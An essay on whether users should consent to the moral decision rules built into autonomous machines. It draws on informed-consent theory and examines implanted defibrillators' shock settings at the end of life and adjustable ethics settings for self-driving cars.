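# Should users consent to the moral decision rules built into autonomous machines?

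## What it would mean to consent to a machine's decision rule

Autonomous machines sense their surroundings and act without waiting for instructions from a person. Some work where people can get hurt and where protecting one person may endanger another. For example, a car that swerves to spare a cyclist can endanger its own passenger. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the machine will do in such cases. Whether they should first ask the people affected is a question in the ethics of technology. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from medicine, where informed consent replaced simple trust in the doctor during the twentieth century.

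A driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco drove in the oncoming lane near Mission and Second streets, passing four oncoming vehicles and several cyclists before it merged back, Government Technology reported. Waymo said the car had detected a possible fallen person in a crowd, pulled out once the opposing lane was clear, and then kept its distance to avoid cutting anyone off. It may have been sensible to drive on the wrong side of the road to give the crowd more room, but nobody had asked the oncoming drivers, the cyclists or any passenger whether they agreed to that trade-off.

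A "decision rule" is anything in a machine's design that determines what it does when interests conflict in a dangerous situation. It can be a written rule. For example, Mobileye's driving model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalises five "common sense" rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) points out that engineers still have to turn each rule into calculations for particular situations on the road.

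A decision rule can also be a set of numerical weights. Suppose the software gives an injury to a pedestrian a weight of 10 and an injury to a passenger a weight of 8. A manoeuvre with a 2% chance of injuring the pedestrian then has an expected harm of 0.2, and one with a 3% chance of injuring the passenger has an expected harm of 0.24. The car picks the lower figure and puts the pedestrian at risk. If the passenger's weight were 6, the second figure would fall to 0.18 and the car would put the passenger at risk instead. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the ethics of self-driving cars lies in choices like these, in which engineers pick the system's objectives and values, and that the choices should be made openly.

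Or the rule may be learned behaviour. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, has written that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about who should come to harm. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives the example of whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Tesla's network learns how to make these choices from human driving data. A company can publish a written rule, or a table of weights with some explanation, but for a learned system it can do little more than describe how the car tends to behave.

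### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily, after being told and understanding what matters to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats it above all as a condition of legitimacy, without which a substantial intervention in someone's body or private sphere is normally impermissible, even when it would help. Writers usually break the idea into elements. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, list seven, taken from the bioethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision, and authorisation. In medicine, consent also includes the freedom to withdraw. The encyclopedia notes that a patient who changes her mind can usually take back her consent, whereas a person who has agreed to sell a car cannot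 take back the agreement, as though the point of the patient's consent were continuing control.

Beauchamp and Faden limit disclosure to material risks, those that a reasonable patient needs to understand to decide among the alternatives. For a car, this would leave out nearly all of the software but include whether the car ever accepts more danger to its passengers to protect people outside. Courts have also used a professional standard, which requires only what practitioners customarily mention. That would be a poor guide for machines, because if no manufacturer customarily explains how its product ranks people's safety, none has to start. A stricter, individual standard requires disclosing what the particular person would want to know. Someone who could not bear to be spared if a child was harmed instead would need to hear things that other buyers might skip.

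Capacity, also called competence, is the ability to understand, weigh and express a particular decision. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, name four abilities that the legal standards include: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and handling the information rationally. Clinicians judge these abilities separately for each decision, so a patient may have capacity for one decision but not another. Appreciation is probably the hardest of the four for a machine's user. On the minimal reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, it means believing that the information applies to oneself. A buyer may be able to recite what an autonomous car will do in a crash without ever picturing himself in one.

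A person can also complete every step of a consent procedure without really giving permission. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which someone with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally gives another person permission to act. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. They illustrate the difference with Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where people cannot consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. Carol authorises the operation, but her consent has no legal effect.

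The opposite failure, a formal agreement that authorises nothing, is surely more common. Hospital staff speak of "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant to them. Tapping "I agree" under a car's software terms is the same kind of formality, which may satisfy the company's lawyers without authorising anything.

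Authorising an act also takes more than going along with it. In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, a child who submits to a headmaster's spanking has not permitted it, because the child never used any authority of his own. Someone who authorises an act passes authority to another person and takes on some responsibility for what follows. Consent can therefore burden users as well as protect them. An owner who really authorises a rule that favours passengers over pedestrians shares the blame when the rule harms a pedestrian.

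Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, treat consent as a way of waiving particular obligations and rights for a limited purpose, while all others stay in force. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, and the patient waives it for one operation. *Consent as a compositional act* derives three parts of consent from their view: the person who consents, the specific thing consented to, and the specific agent who receives the permission.

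That division is useful when applied to machines. A passenger can waive a company's duty not to throw her hard against the seat belt, but not the duties it owes to a cyclist, because those claims belong to the cyclist. Risks shared with bystanders therefore need a different justification. And if the company replaces the software after the passenger consents, what she agreed to has changed.

Perhaps the medical model of consent should not apply to products. Sellers in most commercial transactions have no legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it, and nobody thinks a change in traffic regulations needs each citizen's consent, even when it greatly alters accident rates. A carmaker could use either comparison, both of which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the same entry concludes that demanding consent procedures become more necessary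 as an intervention grows riskier, more contested in its values or more intimate, and as the person performing it has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A rule that ranks people's safety is plainly contested, and the company that writes it also sells the product. However, the rule is very unlikely to decide a given passenger's fate on a given trip. The case for a full medical consent procedure therefore looks a good deal stronger for a device implanted in someone's chest than for a taxi ride.

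### Understanding, accepting and choosing

People who call for consent to machine ethics may want users to understand the rule, to accept a fixed rule before the machine runs on it, or to choose the rule themselves. These are easy to confuse, and *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) moves between them within a few sentences. It cites the view that engineers have no moral right to make hard, high-stakes ethical decisions for users, which suggests that users should choose the rule. It then objects to "take it or leave it" agreements, which concerns the terms on which users accept a rule. Finally, it describes informed consent as telling the user how the system behaves in normal and critical conditions, which provides only understanding.

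The "take it or leave it" complaint comes from *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert group's report for the European Commission. Aalto University's (2021) list of the group's recommendations groups informed consent with informational privacy, and recommends managing crash dilemmas through principles of risk distribution. So the experts seem to have been thinking more about personal data than crashes, and their report lends less support to consent for crash behaviour than the borrowed phrase suggests.

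If the aim of consent is for the user to understand the rule, she needs a plain account of what the machine does when interests conflict, with a few typical cases, but she doesn't need to be offered an alternative. The account is useful even to people who have no say in the rule. For example, a pedestrian who knows that a car will brake in its lane and never swerve knows to get out of that lane.

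To accept a machine's rule, the user must also be told what happens if she refuses, what the alternatives are and how dangerous they are, who else bears the risk, and whether the company may change the rule later. She does not have to design anything. In intensive-care medicine, *Practical approaches to the tasks of preserving autonomy and respecting vulnerability* distinguishes informed consent, where the patient or relatives expressly make the choice, from "informed assent", where an informed patient agrees to leave the decision to the clinician. Most users who accept a machine's rule would be delegating the decision in a similar way.

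To choose between settings, a user needs to know how each one shifts risk, who bears that risk, and who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Jason Millar's idea that a device can act as a "moral proxy", answering a moral question on its user's behalf, lends support to offering this choice. Yet a menu of settings does not guarantee that users understand or accept a rule, and users can do both without one. An owner can pick "protect passengers first" without knowing how it affects cyclists, while another may fully understand and accept a fixed rule and have no wish to write her own.

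Acceptance also means little if the consequences of refusing are bad enough, though it is hard to say how bad they must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers hold that his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. That reasoning wrongly implies that a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant medicine does not consent to it either, and that her doctors may not give it to her. One possible solution is to say that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly closes off the person's options, as a robber's does.

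Applied to machines, this separates cases that look alike. A patient who needs an implant and must accept the manufacturer's rule with it lacks other options because of her illness, not because the manufacturer has coerced her. An owner whose paid-for car will lose functions tomorrow unless he accepts a new rule has much stronger grounds for complaint. But even though the patient consents freely, the manufacturer cannot cite her consent as evidence that she thinks the rule fair, because she would have accepted nearly any rule that came with the device.

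### Consent to something that happens too fast

Consent can take several forms, and the differences matter once a machine acts faster than a person can answer.

- Express consent is permission that someone states or signs.
- Tacit consent is conduct that signals permission by convention, as when a patient silently holds out an arm for the needle.
- Advance consent is permission given now for an act that may happen later, when nobody can ask the person. A medical advance directive is the usual example.
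- Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree to a rule under fair conditions, whether or not anyone asks them.

Tacit consent is appealing for machines because it takes no effort to collect. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns that it is too easily inferred, since people may fail to object because they have not noticed, are idle or cynical, or fear the consequences of objecting. Climbing into a driverless taxi presumably signals consent to being driven, but no convention makes it signal consent to how the software weighs the passenger against a cyclist.

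Hypothetical consent is a prediction about what people would agree to. Doctors who treat an unconscious stranger often speak of "presumed" consent, which critics call a fiction because the stranger has agreed to nothing. The phrase is defensible if it means only that the stranger would have agreed if able to decide. Such a prediction may help to justify a law or a design standard, but it does not mean that anyone has given permission.

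Permission has to come before the act it permits, which is difficult when a machine must act quickly. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so if a passenger needs a second and a half to see the danger, understand the options and answer, the car has already gone about 45 metres. She can then have a say only through agreement in advance, an override (a means of stopping or reversing the machine's action as it happens), or a review afterwards.

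People can agree in advance while they are calm, which helps with the four abilities. Someone in cardiac arrest has none of them. But people may have been healthier, younger or childless when they agreed. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that what patients with mid-stage dementia value now can matter more than the directive they once wrote, even when they can no longer make treatment decisions. People who consent in advance also tend to have little information, because nobody can describe the eventual emergency. *Advance research directives*, on people who agree ahead of time to take part in studies, considers making the validity of consent independent of how much the person understands, and treating consent as a declaration that changes what others may do. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* takes the stricter view that even a competent, willing person must understand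 what she is authorising.

An override gives passengers some of a patient's freedom to withdraw. *Contentment is not consent* emphasises that a refusal has moral and legal force even when it comes from someone who could not have given valid consent. On that view, a terrified passenger who hits the stop button deserves to be heard, even though her consent would not be valid in that state. The comparison with a hospital patient is imperfect, though, because the button takes time to press, and a car that stops dead on a motorway may kill somebody else, which a refused operation seldom does.

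A review after the event comes too late for a person to give permission. Waymo's statement about Mission Street was an explanation given afterwards. Researchers in emergency medicine often cannot get consent before they must act, but they may debrief patients later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this debriefing as an element of informed consent that remains possible when the rest is not. For machines, a review can establish what happened and who should pay, and the person can refuse to use the machine again.

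### Agreeing to a rule and agreeing to an act

People usually accept a rule in advance, and the machine then produces particular acts. Consent to the rule does not simply carry over to the acts because, as O'Neill explains, people consent to something under a description. Their consent does not automatically cover what the description logically implies, what the act causes, or details the description leaves out. A patient who agrees to a genetic test has not agreed to receive bad news if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Similarly, a passenger may agree that her car should keep total injuries as low as possible without ever having considered that this could include steering into a wall on the side where her son is sitting. She can then say without contradiction that she never agreed to that.

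Faden and Beauchamp allow for broader consent, in which a person authorises someone else to act within general guidelines. In an unusual case, a patient could hand every treatment decision to the doctor. Since 2018, American federal rules have let people who donate blood in a trial permit its use in future trials without consenting to each one. Bioethicists tend to disapprove of unlimited permission, but they do not reject every general permission.

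A passenger could likewise give a company authority to act within a rule. The swerve into the wall would then be permitted because it fell under the rule, even though she had never agreed to that particular swerve. The scope of that authority depends on what she understood the rule to cover. It is quite broad if the company told her that the car might swerve into a wall, as well as giving her the slogan about fewer injuries. Informing her is harder when the car's behaviour is learned, because the company itself may be unable to list the hard cases. An owner who hears only that the car drives as careful people do has permitted careful driving, but not a manoeuvre that no careful driver would attempt, whatever she signed.

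## The implanted defibrillator that decides whether to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, is a small device that surgeons place in the chest, usually with wires running into the heart. It monitors the heartbeat and delivers an electric shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Some patients receive one after surviving a cardiac arrest, and others because a weak heart puts them at high risk of one. If anyone can give informed consent to a machine's decision rule, a patient with an ICD should be able to, because she bears almost all of the risk of an unwanted or missed shock and has doctors whose job includes explaining the device to her.

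### From a fast heartbeat to a shock

Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, describe the sequence in their employer's devices.

1. An electrode in the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, senses each beat, and the device measures the interval since the previous one. At 200 beats a minute the interval is 0.3 seconds.
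2. The device compares each interval with a threshold that a doctor has programmed. The default for a single threshold is 200 beats a minute. The doctor can add lower thresholds, by default 160 and 140, each with its own treatment.
3. When eight of the last ten beats are fast, a timer starts. It goes back to zero if fewer than six of the last ten are fast.
4. When the timer runs out, the device can check for rhythms that it should leave alone. For example, the heart of someone running upstairs speeds up gradually, while dangerous rhythms usually begin abruptly. Some models also compare the electrical signal with a stored recording of the patient's normal beat.
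5. If nothing rules out treatment, the device either starts pacing or charges for a shock. Pacing means a burst of small electrical pulses, slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm, that can interrupt the abnormal one. *Prospective study of continuous rhythm monitoring* specifies eight pulses at 88% of the interval between beats, followed by shocks if the burst fails.

At 210 beats a minute, eight beats take about 2.3 seconds. With a 2.5-second timer, treatment begins a little under five seconds after the rhythm starts, and charging for a shock takes several seconds more. Doctors often program a longer wait. At the hospital described in *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, devices had to count 30 of 40 beats faster than 200 a minute, which takes about nine seconds. Above 250 a minute, they needed far fewer beats, because circulation can fail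 quickly at that speed. A patient may be awake throughout, but she has no button to cancel the shock.

A longer wait gives a harmless or passing rhythm more time to end without treatment, but if the rhythm is lethal, the patient goes longer without proper circulation. MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial funded by Boston Scientific, compared three ways of setting the timer.

| Beats a minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
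|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | no treatment, monitoring only | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Both alternatives led to fewer unnecessary treatments than the conventional settings, and Zanker and colleagues say the high-rate settings may also have reduced deaths. Doctors still program very different settings. In *Real World Performance of an Individualized Antitachycardia Pacing Algorithm*, the threshold for treating slower dangerous rhythms ranged from 100 to 200 beats a minute across 268 patients, and the number of fast beats required ranged from 12 to 100. For the fastest rhythms, 81% of patients had the manufacturer's default count.

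### A shock for someone who is dying

Every input in that sequence is electrical. It includes neither a diagnosis of terminal cancer nor a do-not-resuscitate order, so a dying man with a fast rhythm gets the same shock as a man who could live another twenty years. A clinician can turn off the shock function with an external programmer and leave any pacemaker function running. A magnet held over the device suspends shocks temporarily. Otherwise, the setting determines whether there is an attempt to keep the patient alive.

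Shocking a dying patient can be cruel. When a dangerous rhythm keeps returning in a patient beyond recovery, the device may deliver dozens of shocks that only prolong the dying, according to *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU*. Sweden requires the removal of every ICD after death, so researchers could read what the devices had recorded. Of the 125 patients whose devices they analysed, 31% had received shocks in their last 24 hours, according to Gerstenfeld's *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?*. Baibars, Alraies and colleagues report in *Can patients opt to turn off implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* that 52% of the patients had do-not-resuscitate orders. Among those with orders, 65% still had an active device a day before death, according to an editorial quoted in Heart Sisters' *Implantable cardiac defibrillator shocks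 vs. “careful and kind” end-of-life care* (2025).

Those rates may be too high for ICD patients in general, because 82% of the Swedish patients had already survived a dangerous rhythm, whereas many people now get the device as a precaution (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*). But the mismatch between orders and settings also occurs in Japan. In *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, 27 of 39 patients with do-not-resuscitate orders kept active devices, and five of them received shocks after the order.

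An active implanted defibrillator does not always contradict a do-not-resuscitate order. Someone might dread chest compressions and a ventilator but accept a shock that is over in an instant. A doctor cannot tell from the order alone which view a patient holds, and has to ask.

### Millar's argument that the device is a moral proxy

Jason Millar built his account of machine ethics on this device. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), he rejects the common view that artefacts are morally neutral and that only their designers and users deserve moral scrutiny. He begins with human proxies, the people who make medical decisions for patients who cannot. A proxy has to convey what the patient would want and set aside their own preferences, which is hard. In a Canadian case, the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old refused a routine operation to unblock a shunt draining fluid from his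 brain, because they thought it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled against them after a dispute over whether they could separate their son's interests from their own. Millar concludes that an ideal proxy makes no decision and only passes on the patient's wishes.

He then introduces Jane, a fictional patient based on first-person accounts. During a meeting at work, her ICD saves her life with seven series of shocks, each like a horse's kick in the chest. Without the device, colleagues and paramedics would have had to decide to resuscitate her and then do it. The ICD does both. Its circuits carry out the attempt, and its on-off setting supplies the decision, because an active device accepts resuscitation on Jane's behalf and an inactive one declines it. Millar argues only that designers should treat the device as a proxy because its effects on Jane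 are of the same moral kind as a human proxy's. This argument does not require the device to have a mind.

If the ICD is a proxy, the norms for proxies and for informed consent apply to it. A doctor who resuscitates a patient against her known wishes, for her own good, acts paternalistically. Millar thinks a device can put a patient in the same position if she never learned that the setting existed, or if changing it is so burdensome that she gives up. He considers undisclosed defaults somewhat problematic even when they happen to suit the patient, because she has handed over moral authority without knowing it. He concludes that designers should require users to explicitly switch on morally significant modes, and that users should learn which modes those are. He extends this argument to self-driving cars.

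Millar's conclusion is easier to accept than his analogy between the device and a human proxy. A human proxy can learn that the cancer has spread and consider what the patient would want now. An ICD doesn't have that information, so it is more like a standing order. Millar suggests that well-designed devices might come closer to the ideal proxy than biased, emotional relatives do, but a lack of bias is not much help without information about the patient's circumstances. If anything, the comparison to a standing order strengthens his complaint about defaults, because the order stays in force until somebody cancels it, and a patient who has never heard of it cannot ask for that.

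It is less clear which modes a patient should have to switch on. Requiring Jane to activate the shocks would add little, since she had surgery to get them. But she may never have agreed to keep receiving them during a final illness. The thresholds and timers also matter morally, because they balance needless pain against the danger of delay, but very few patients could choose sensibly between a threshold of 16 fast beats and one of 30.

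### The danger of giving patients the switch

Jane cannot turn off her ICD herself. Millar allows that lawyers, ethicists, clinicians and patients may have agreed on this arrangement for good reason, so that nobody turns off a device by accident, in haste, while confused, or without realising it. He replies that designers should prevent accidents, but that a competent patient's deliberate choice is not an accident. Putting an expert between her and the switch could be as objectionable as putting one between her and a human proxy.

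*The Curious Case of the De-ICD* gives some idea of how such an expert may behave. The patient wanted to be rid of his device. Although his clinicians judged him competent, they spent more than eight months arguing with him and cajoling him, without success, and later described their own conduct as "at times aggressive" paternalism. A patient can refuse an ICD, but the refusal may take a long time to have any effect when only a clinician can act on it.

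Millar's reply is weaker against the worry that patients will decide in haste. Someone who has just been through seven series of shocks may pass every ordinary test of capacity and still choose, out of terror, something she would regret a week later. A switch that worked only after she confirmed her choice on two separate days would guard against this without giving a doctor a veto. But it would be useless to someone with hours to live, who would still need a clinician or a nurse with a magnet.

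### Joe, who changes his mind

Dementia makes a patient-operated switch harder to defend. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues imagine Joe, a heart patient with a pacemaker and an ICD. He obtained a do-not-resuscitate order years ago and now has early dementia. His cardiologist tells him that restarting his heart would be very painful and would probably have to be done repeatedly. Neither the doctor nor Joe's wife can tell whether he understands, but he asks to have the ICD turned off at his next visit, then changes his mind once he is home.

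Burton and colleagues do not say whether the cardiologist should remind the patient of his request or wait for him to bring it up. They conclude that consent is a process that never finishes, because a patient's goals can always change. It is also deliberately inefficient, because the expert has to make sure the patient understands, and the patient gets time to reconsider. In their example, a manufacturer sends a software update to every implant at once. This is much easier if having the implant counts as agreeing to all later updates, but a patient whose condition or wishes have changed may not want the new version. They do not demand this inefficiency everywhere. A dishwasher, for example, needs no renewed permission because its owner already understands and intends what it does.

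To keep the burden manageable, they propose tiered consent, modelled on software installers that offer a standard or a custom installation. A user could accept the defaults or set each component separately, and could choose how often to be reminded to review the choices. They have apps in mind, but the scheme would also suit an ICD well. Every patient would have to say whether the shocks should continue once she is dying. Those who wanted to could also say whether they would rather risk fainting or an unnecessary shock, and a doctor would translate the answer into thresholds and timers. Almost no patient would need to choose the beat counts.

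Their other proposal is "decisional-executive capacity", which means being fit both to make a decision and to carry it out in a way one will later be happy with. Doctors usually test only the first part, because if Joe decides to turn off his ICD, a professional does it for him. With most technology, the user has to both decide and act. A drunk person may send an email they had long intended to send, but write it in a way that defeats its purpose. If Joe controlled the switch himself, he would need more capacity than he does now, since he would have to remember his decision and find the right setting.

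Burton and colleagues suggest that AI might judge patients' capacity to decide more fairly than doctors, who are more likely to find capacity in patients who agree with them. That may be true, but a system that declared Joe unfit to decide would also be applying a decision rule, and he would have just as good a claim to be consulted about that rule.

Joe's doctors should probably leave his ICD's shocks on for now. If that is a mistake, he may suffer pain, but they can still turn the shocks off next week, whereas he may die if they turn them off by mistake. This reasoning holds only while a shock could give him time that he would value, so it weakens as he gets closer to death from something else. The claim in *Contentment is not consent* that a refusal counts even when the person lacks capacity doesn't help much here, because by telling his doctors to leave the device alone, Joe refuses one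 intervention and accepts another.

### What an advance directive can settle

An implanted defibrillator acts within seconds, so the obvious way for patients to control it is to consent in advance through a directive. Agreeing to the implant is itself advance consent, since the patient permits shocks that may come years later while she is unconscious.

Joe has made conflicting advance decisions. He accepted a device that restarts his heart, but he also obtained an order against restarting it. The device acts on his acceptance because that is the decision someone programmed into it. An advance directive could resolve the conflict by specifying when to turn off the ICD, but few seem to do this. In a survey of patients' views on deactivation, 53% had advance directives, but only one person's directive mentioned the device.

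Writing a useful instruction is also hard. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* observes that living wills were often too vague or too specific to guide care. "No heroic measures" does not make clear whether an ICD that has not delivered a shock in six years counts as heroic. "Turn off the shocks if I have terminal cancer" is clear, but it does not apply to someone dying of heart failure. Heart failure also tends to progress through crises and partial recoveries, so doctors often cannot recognise the last decline until it is nearly over.

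Somebody also has to carry out the directive. *ICD‐Related Emergencies in Prehospital Care* found that Polish paramedics commonly reported encountering ICD patients but rarely had access to the magnets that suspend shocks. The American Academy of Family Physicians notes that fewer than one in ten hospices have an official policy on deactivation.

If a patient with capacity changes her mind, her current wish replaces the directive. Once she has lost capacity, the directive and her current wish may conflict, and the document cannot settle which should prevail. A directive works better if she has also appointed someone to decide for her, because that person can consider what has happened since she wrote it. Millar started from this kind of human proxy.

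The device's speed is a poor reason not to ask patients for consent, because clinicians can ask again at each check-up, consultation or replacement operation. The patients al Jaff and colleagues studied had active shock therapy for a median of 5.7 years, with a device check every six months and at least one consultation with a cardiologist a year. Nearly half (47%) had an operation to replace the device's generator, and 11% had one in their last year of life.

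### What doctors told patients

The European Heart Rhythm Association and the Heart Rhythm Society have had consensus statements on deactivation since 2010. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* summarises their advice, which is to discuss deactivation in good time and repeatedly. The guidance treats deactivation as withdrawing a treatment, ethically and legally distinct from euthanasia and assisted suicide. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* reports that professional societies still recommend the discussion, but that families and clinicians find it painful because they associate the device with protection.

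In a classic study published in 2004, before that guidance, Nathan Goldstein and colleagues interviewed the next of kin of 100 people who had died after receiving ICDs at Yale. According to Baibars and colleagues, only 27 relatives said that a clinician had discussed deactivation, and eight reported a shock in the patient's final minutes. Goldstein told Relias Media, in *Who decides when to turn off lifesaving devices?*, that patients who seemed unconscious grimaced when shocked. The relatives may not have known of every conversation or shock, but even by 2018 the share who had discussed deactivation had risen only to about 35%.

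Surveys show what patients don't know when those conversations don't happen. The American College of Cardiology's *Studies Find Patients Uniformed About ICD Shocks at End of Life* (2016) describes a survey by Silvia del Castillo and colleagues of 243 ICD patients at three Spanish hospitals. Most understood why they had the device and what it did, but only 64% knew that shocks hurt. Another misconception, held by 21%, was that deactivation would stop the heart at once, when it only leaves a future dangerous rhythm untreated. A patient who believes this might well refuse deactivation solely because she thinks it would kill her immediately. In a more recent European study that al Jaff and colleagues cite, only 25% of patients knew at implantation that they could consider deactivation at the end of life.

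Doctors may avoid discussing deactivation out of kindness, and some patients are reluctant to talk about it. But many of the patients interviewed for *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’* said they would be comfortable discussing it and thought they should hear about it before the operation. Clinicians misjudged how much these patients wanted to know. WISDOM, a randomised trial at six American medical centres described in *Symptom prevalence in patients with advanced heart failure*, tested whether training and automatic reminders would get clinicians to start these conversations. Millar's remedy is to prompt patients instead, because they have more reason to remember.

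The best recent evidence on how often clinicians turn off ICD shocks before death comes from Leiden in the Netherlands, where al Jaff and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,606 ICD patients who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had turned off the shocks in 42% of cases. The rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but nearly all of the rise came before 2015. It was 59% for patients who died of cancer and 45% for those who died of heart failure, which fits the idea that doctors struggle to recognise the final stage of heart failure. The Netherlands is small and densely populated, so clinicians can reach patients at home more easily than in many other countries.

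The deactivation rate should be below 100%, since some patients die without warning and others want their shocks to the end. The timing is more troubling than the rate. Only 26% of the 671 deactivations took place more than a month before death, and 33% took place on the last day of life, when many of the patients were probably too ill to take part in the decision.

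## The self-driving car with ethics settings its owner can adjust

Jason Millar extended his argument about implanted defibrillators to self-driving cars, which can endanger people who never chose to use them. He thinks the person in the car should be able to decide whom it protects when it cannot protect everyone. A control for making that choice is called a personal ethics setting. The alternative is a mandatory ethics setting, a single decision rule that the state imposes on all cars and owners cannot change.

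No car on sale in 2026 appears to offer an ethics setting. Some let the driver choose a profile for speed and driving style, which can change the risk to other people, but they don't let the driver choose whose life comes first. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) notes that industry reports contain comparatively little about such dilemmas. Its example is the easy case of a vehicle with nobody inside, which the delivery company Nuro said could put people's safety ahead of its contents. In 2016, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo said that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners, but had to retract the statement after an outcry (Nyholm, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, 2018).

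### The tunnel problem

Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) presents Millar's tunnel problem. A self-driving car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs into the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel, killing the passenger.

Millar thinks there is no correct answer for designers to apply to everyone, so he asks who has the authority to decide. He argues that for the passenger this is effectively an end-of-life decision, and in medicine the person whose life is at stake makes such decisions. Cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether to be resuscitated. Doctors who impose their own answer act paternalistically, and so would designers who settled the tunnel problem for every passenger. Millar expects people's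 choices to vary. A very old driver might always give up her life for a child, an animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer, and most people might refuse to swerve at all.

Millar applies the duty to ask only to choices serious enough to warrant the user's input. Hospitals likewise assume consent to minor procedures, and a car that needed its user's view on every possible crash would be impossible to design, which would delay a technology that could prevent many deaths. He leaves open how to measure seriousness, which greatly affects which choices qualify. The tunnel problem is a life-or-death choice that hardly anyone will ever face, while how much room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist matters far less each time but comes up on most trips.

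A more basic weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient who refuses chemotherapy kills nobody else, whereas a passenger who refuses to be driven into the wall kills a child, whose claims she cannot waive. Millar's argument therefore applies only to sacrificing the passenger. A designer who sends her into the wall without permission does resemble a paternalistic doctor, but one who won't let her run over the child has not taken away a decision that was hers alone.

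In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2015 book on automated driving, the philosopher Patrick Lin objected to cars that would sacrifice their occupants without having warned them. In his example, a car is on a cliff road when a school bus comes round the corner, partly in its lane. There are 30 people in the two vehicles. If each has a one-in-three chance of dying in a collision, the expected number of deaths is ten, while driving off the cliff kills only the car's occupant. A car designed to minimise deaths would go over the edge. Lin accepts that this may be the right outcome, and that a human driver might choose it. He objects to a machine choosing it for someone who never consented and did not know it was possible. He calls such a sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". He proposes that companies explain such features in advance. Passengers would then understand the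 rule, and could perhaps accept or refuse it, but they would not have a choice of settings.

In Wired in September 2014, Millar proposed that the law treat a failure to obtain the user's informed consent as a product defect. A car that drove its passenger into the wall exactly as its engineers intended could then be defective because nobody had asked for her consent. Such a law would certainly make manufacturers ask, but the question might become one more box to tick in the purchase papers unless courts checked whether buyers had understood it. The law also wouldn't help the child's family, because the defect would lie in how the company had treated the passenger.

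Early opinion seemed to favour Millar. He and the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled Robohub's readers about the tunnel problem. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 44% wanted the passenger to decide what the car does, 33% preferred lawmakers and 12% preferred manufacturers or designers. Most (64%) said that if they were the passenger, the car should carry on and kill the child. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) gives people's reasons. One participant wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." Most of those who chose the passenger appealed to freedom, while those who chose lawmakers wanted impartial, democratic or uniform rules.

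The poll is of historical interest, but it is weak evidence. Just over 110 people took part, 93 men and 20 women. They were readers of a robotics website who chose to respond, and some had presumably just read Millar's article. The question also asked them all to imagine being the passenger. Millar cited the poll in The Conversation as a sign that designers who claim moral authority risk making less trustworthy technology, but a sample like this could not show that.

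### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a possible design for an adjustable car, with a knob that has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and takes the course with the fewest deaths, using a preset preference or a random choice to break ties. When the passengers are not in danger and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one, the knob has no effect, and the car minimises deaths.

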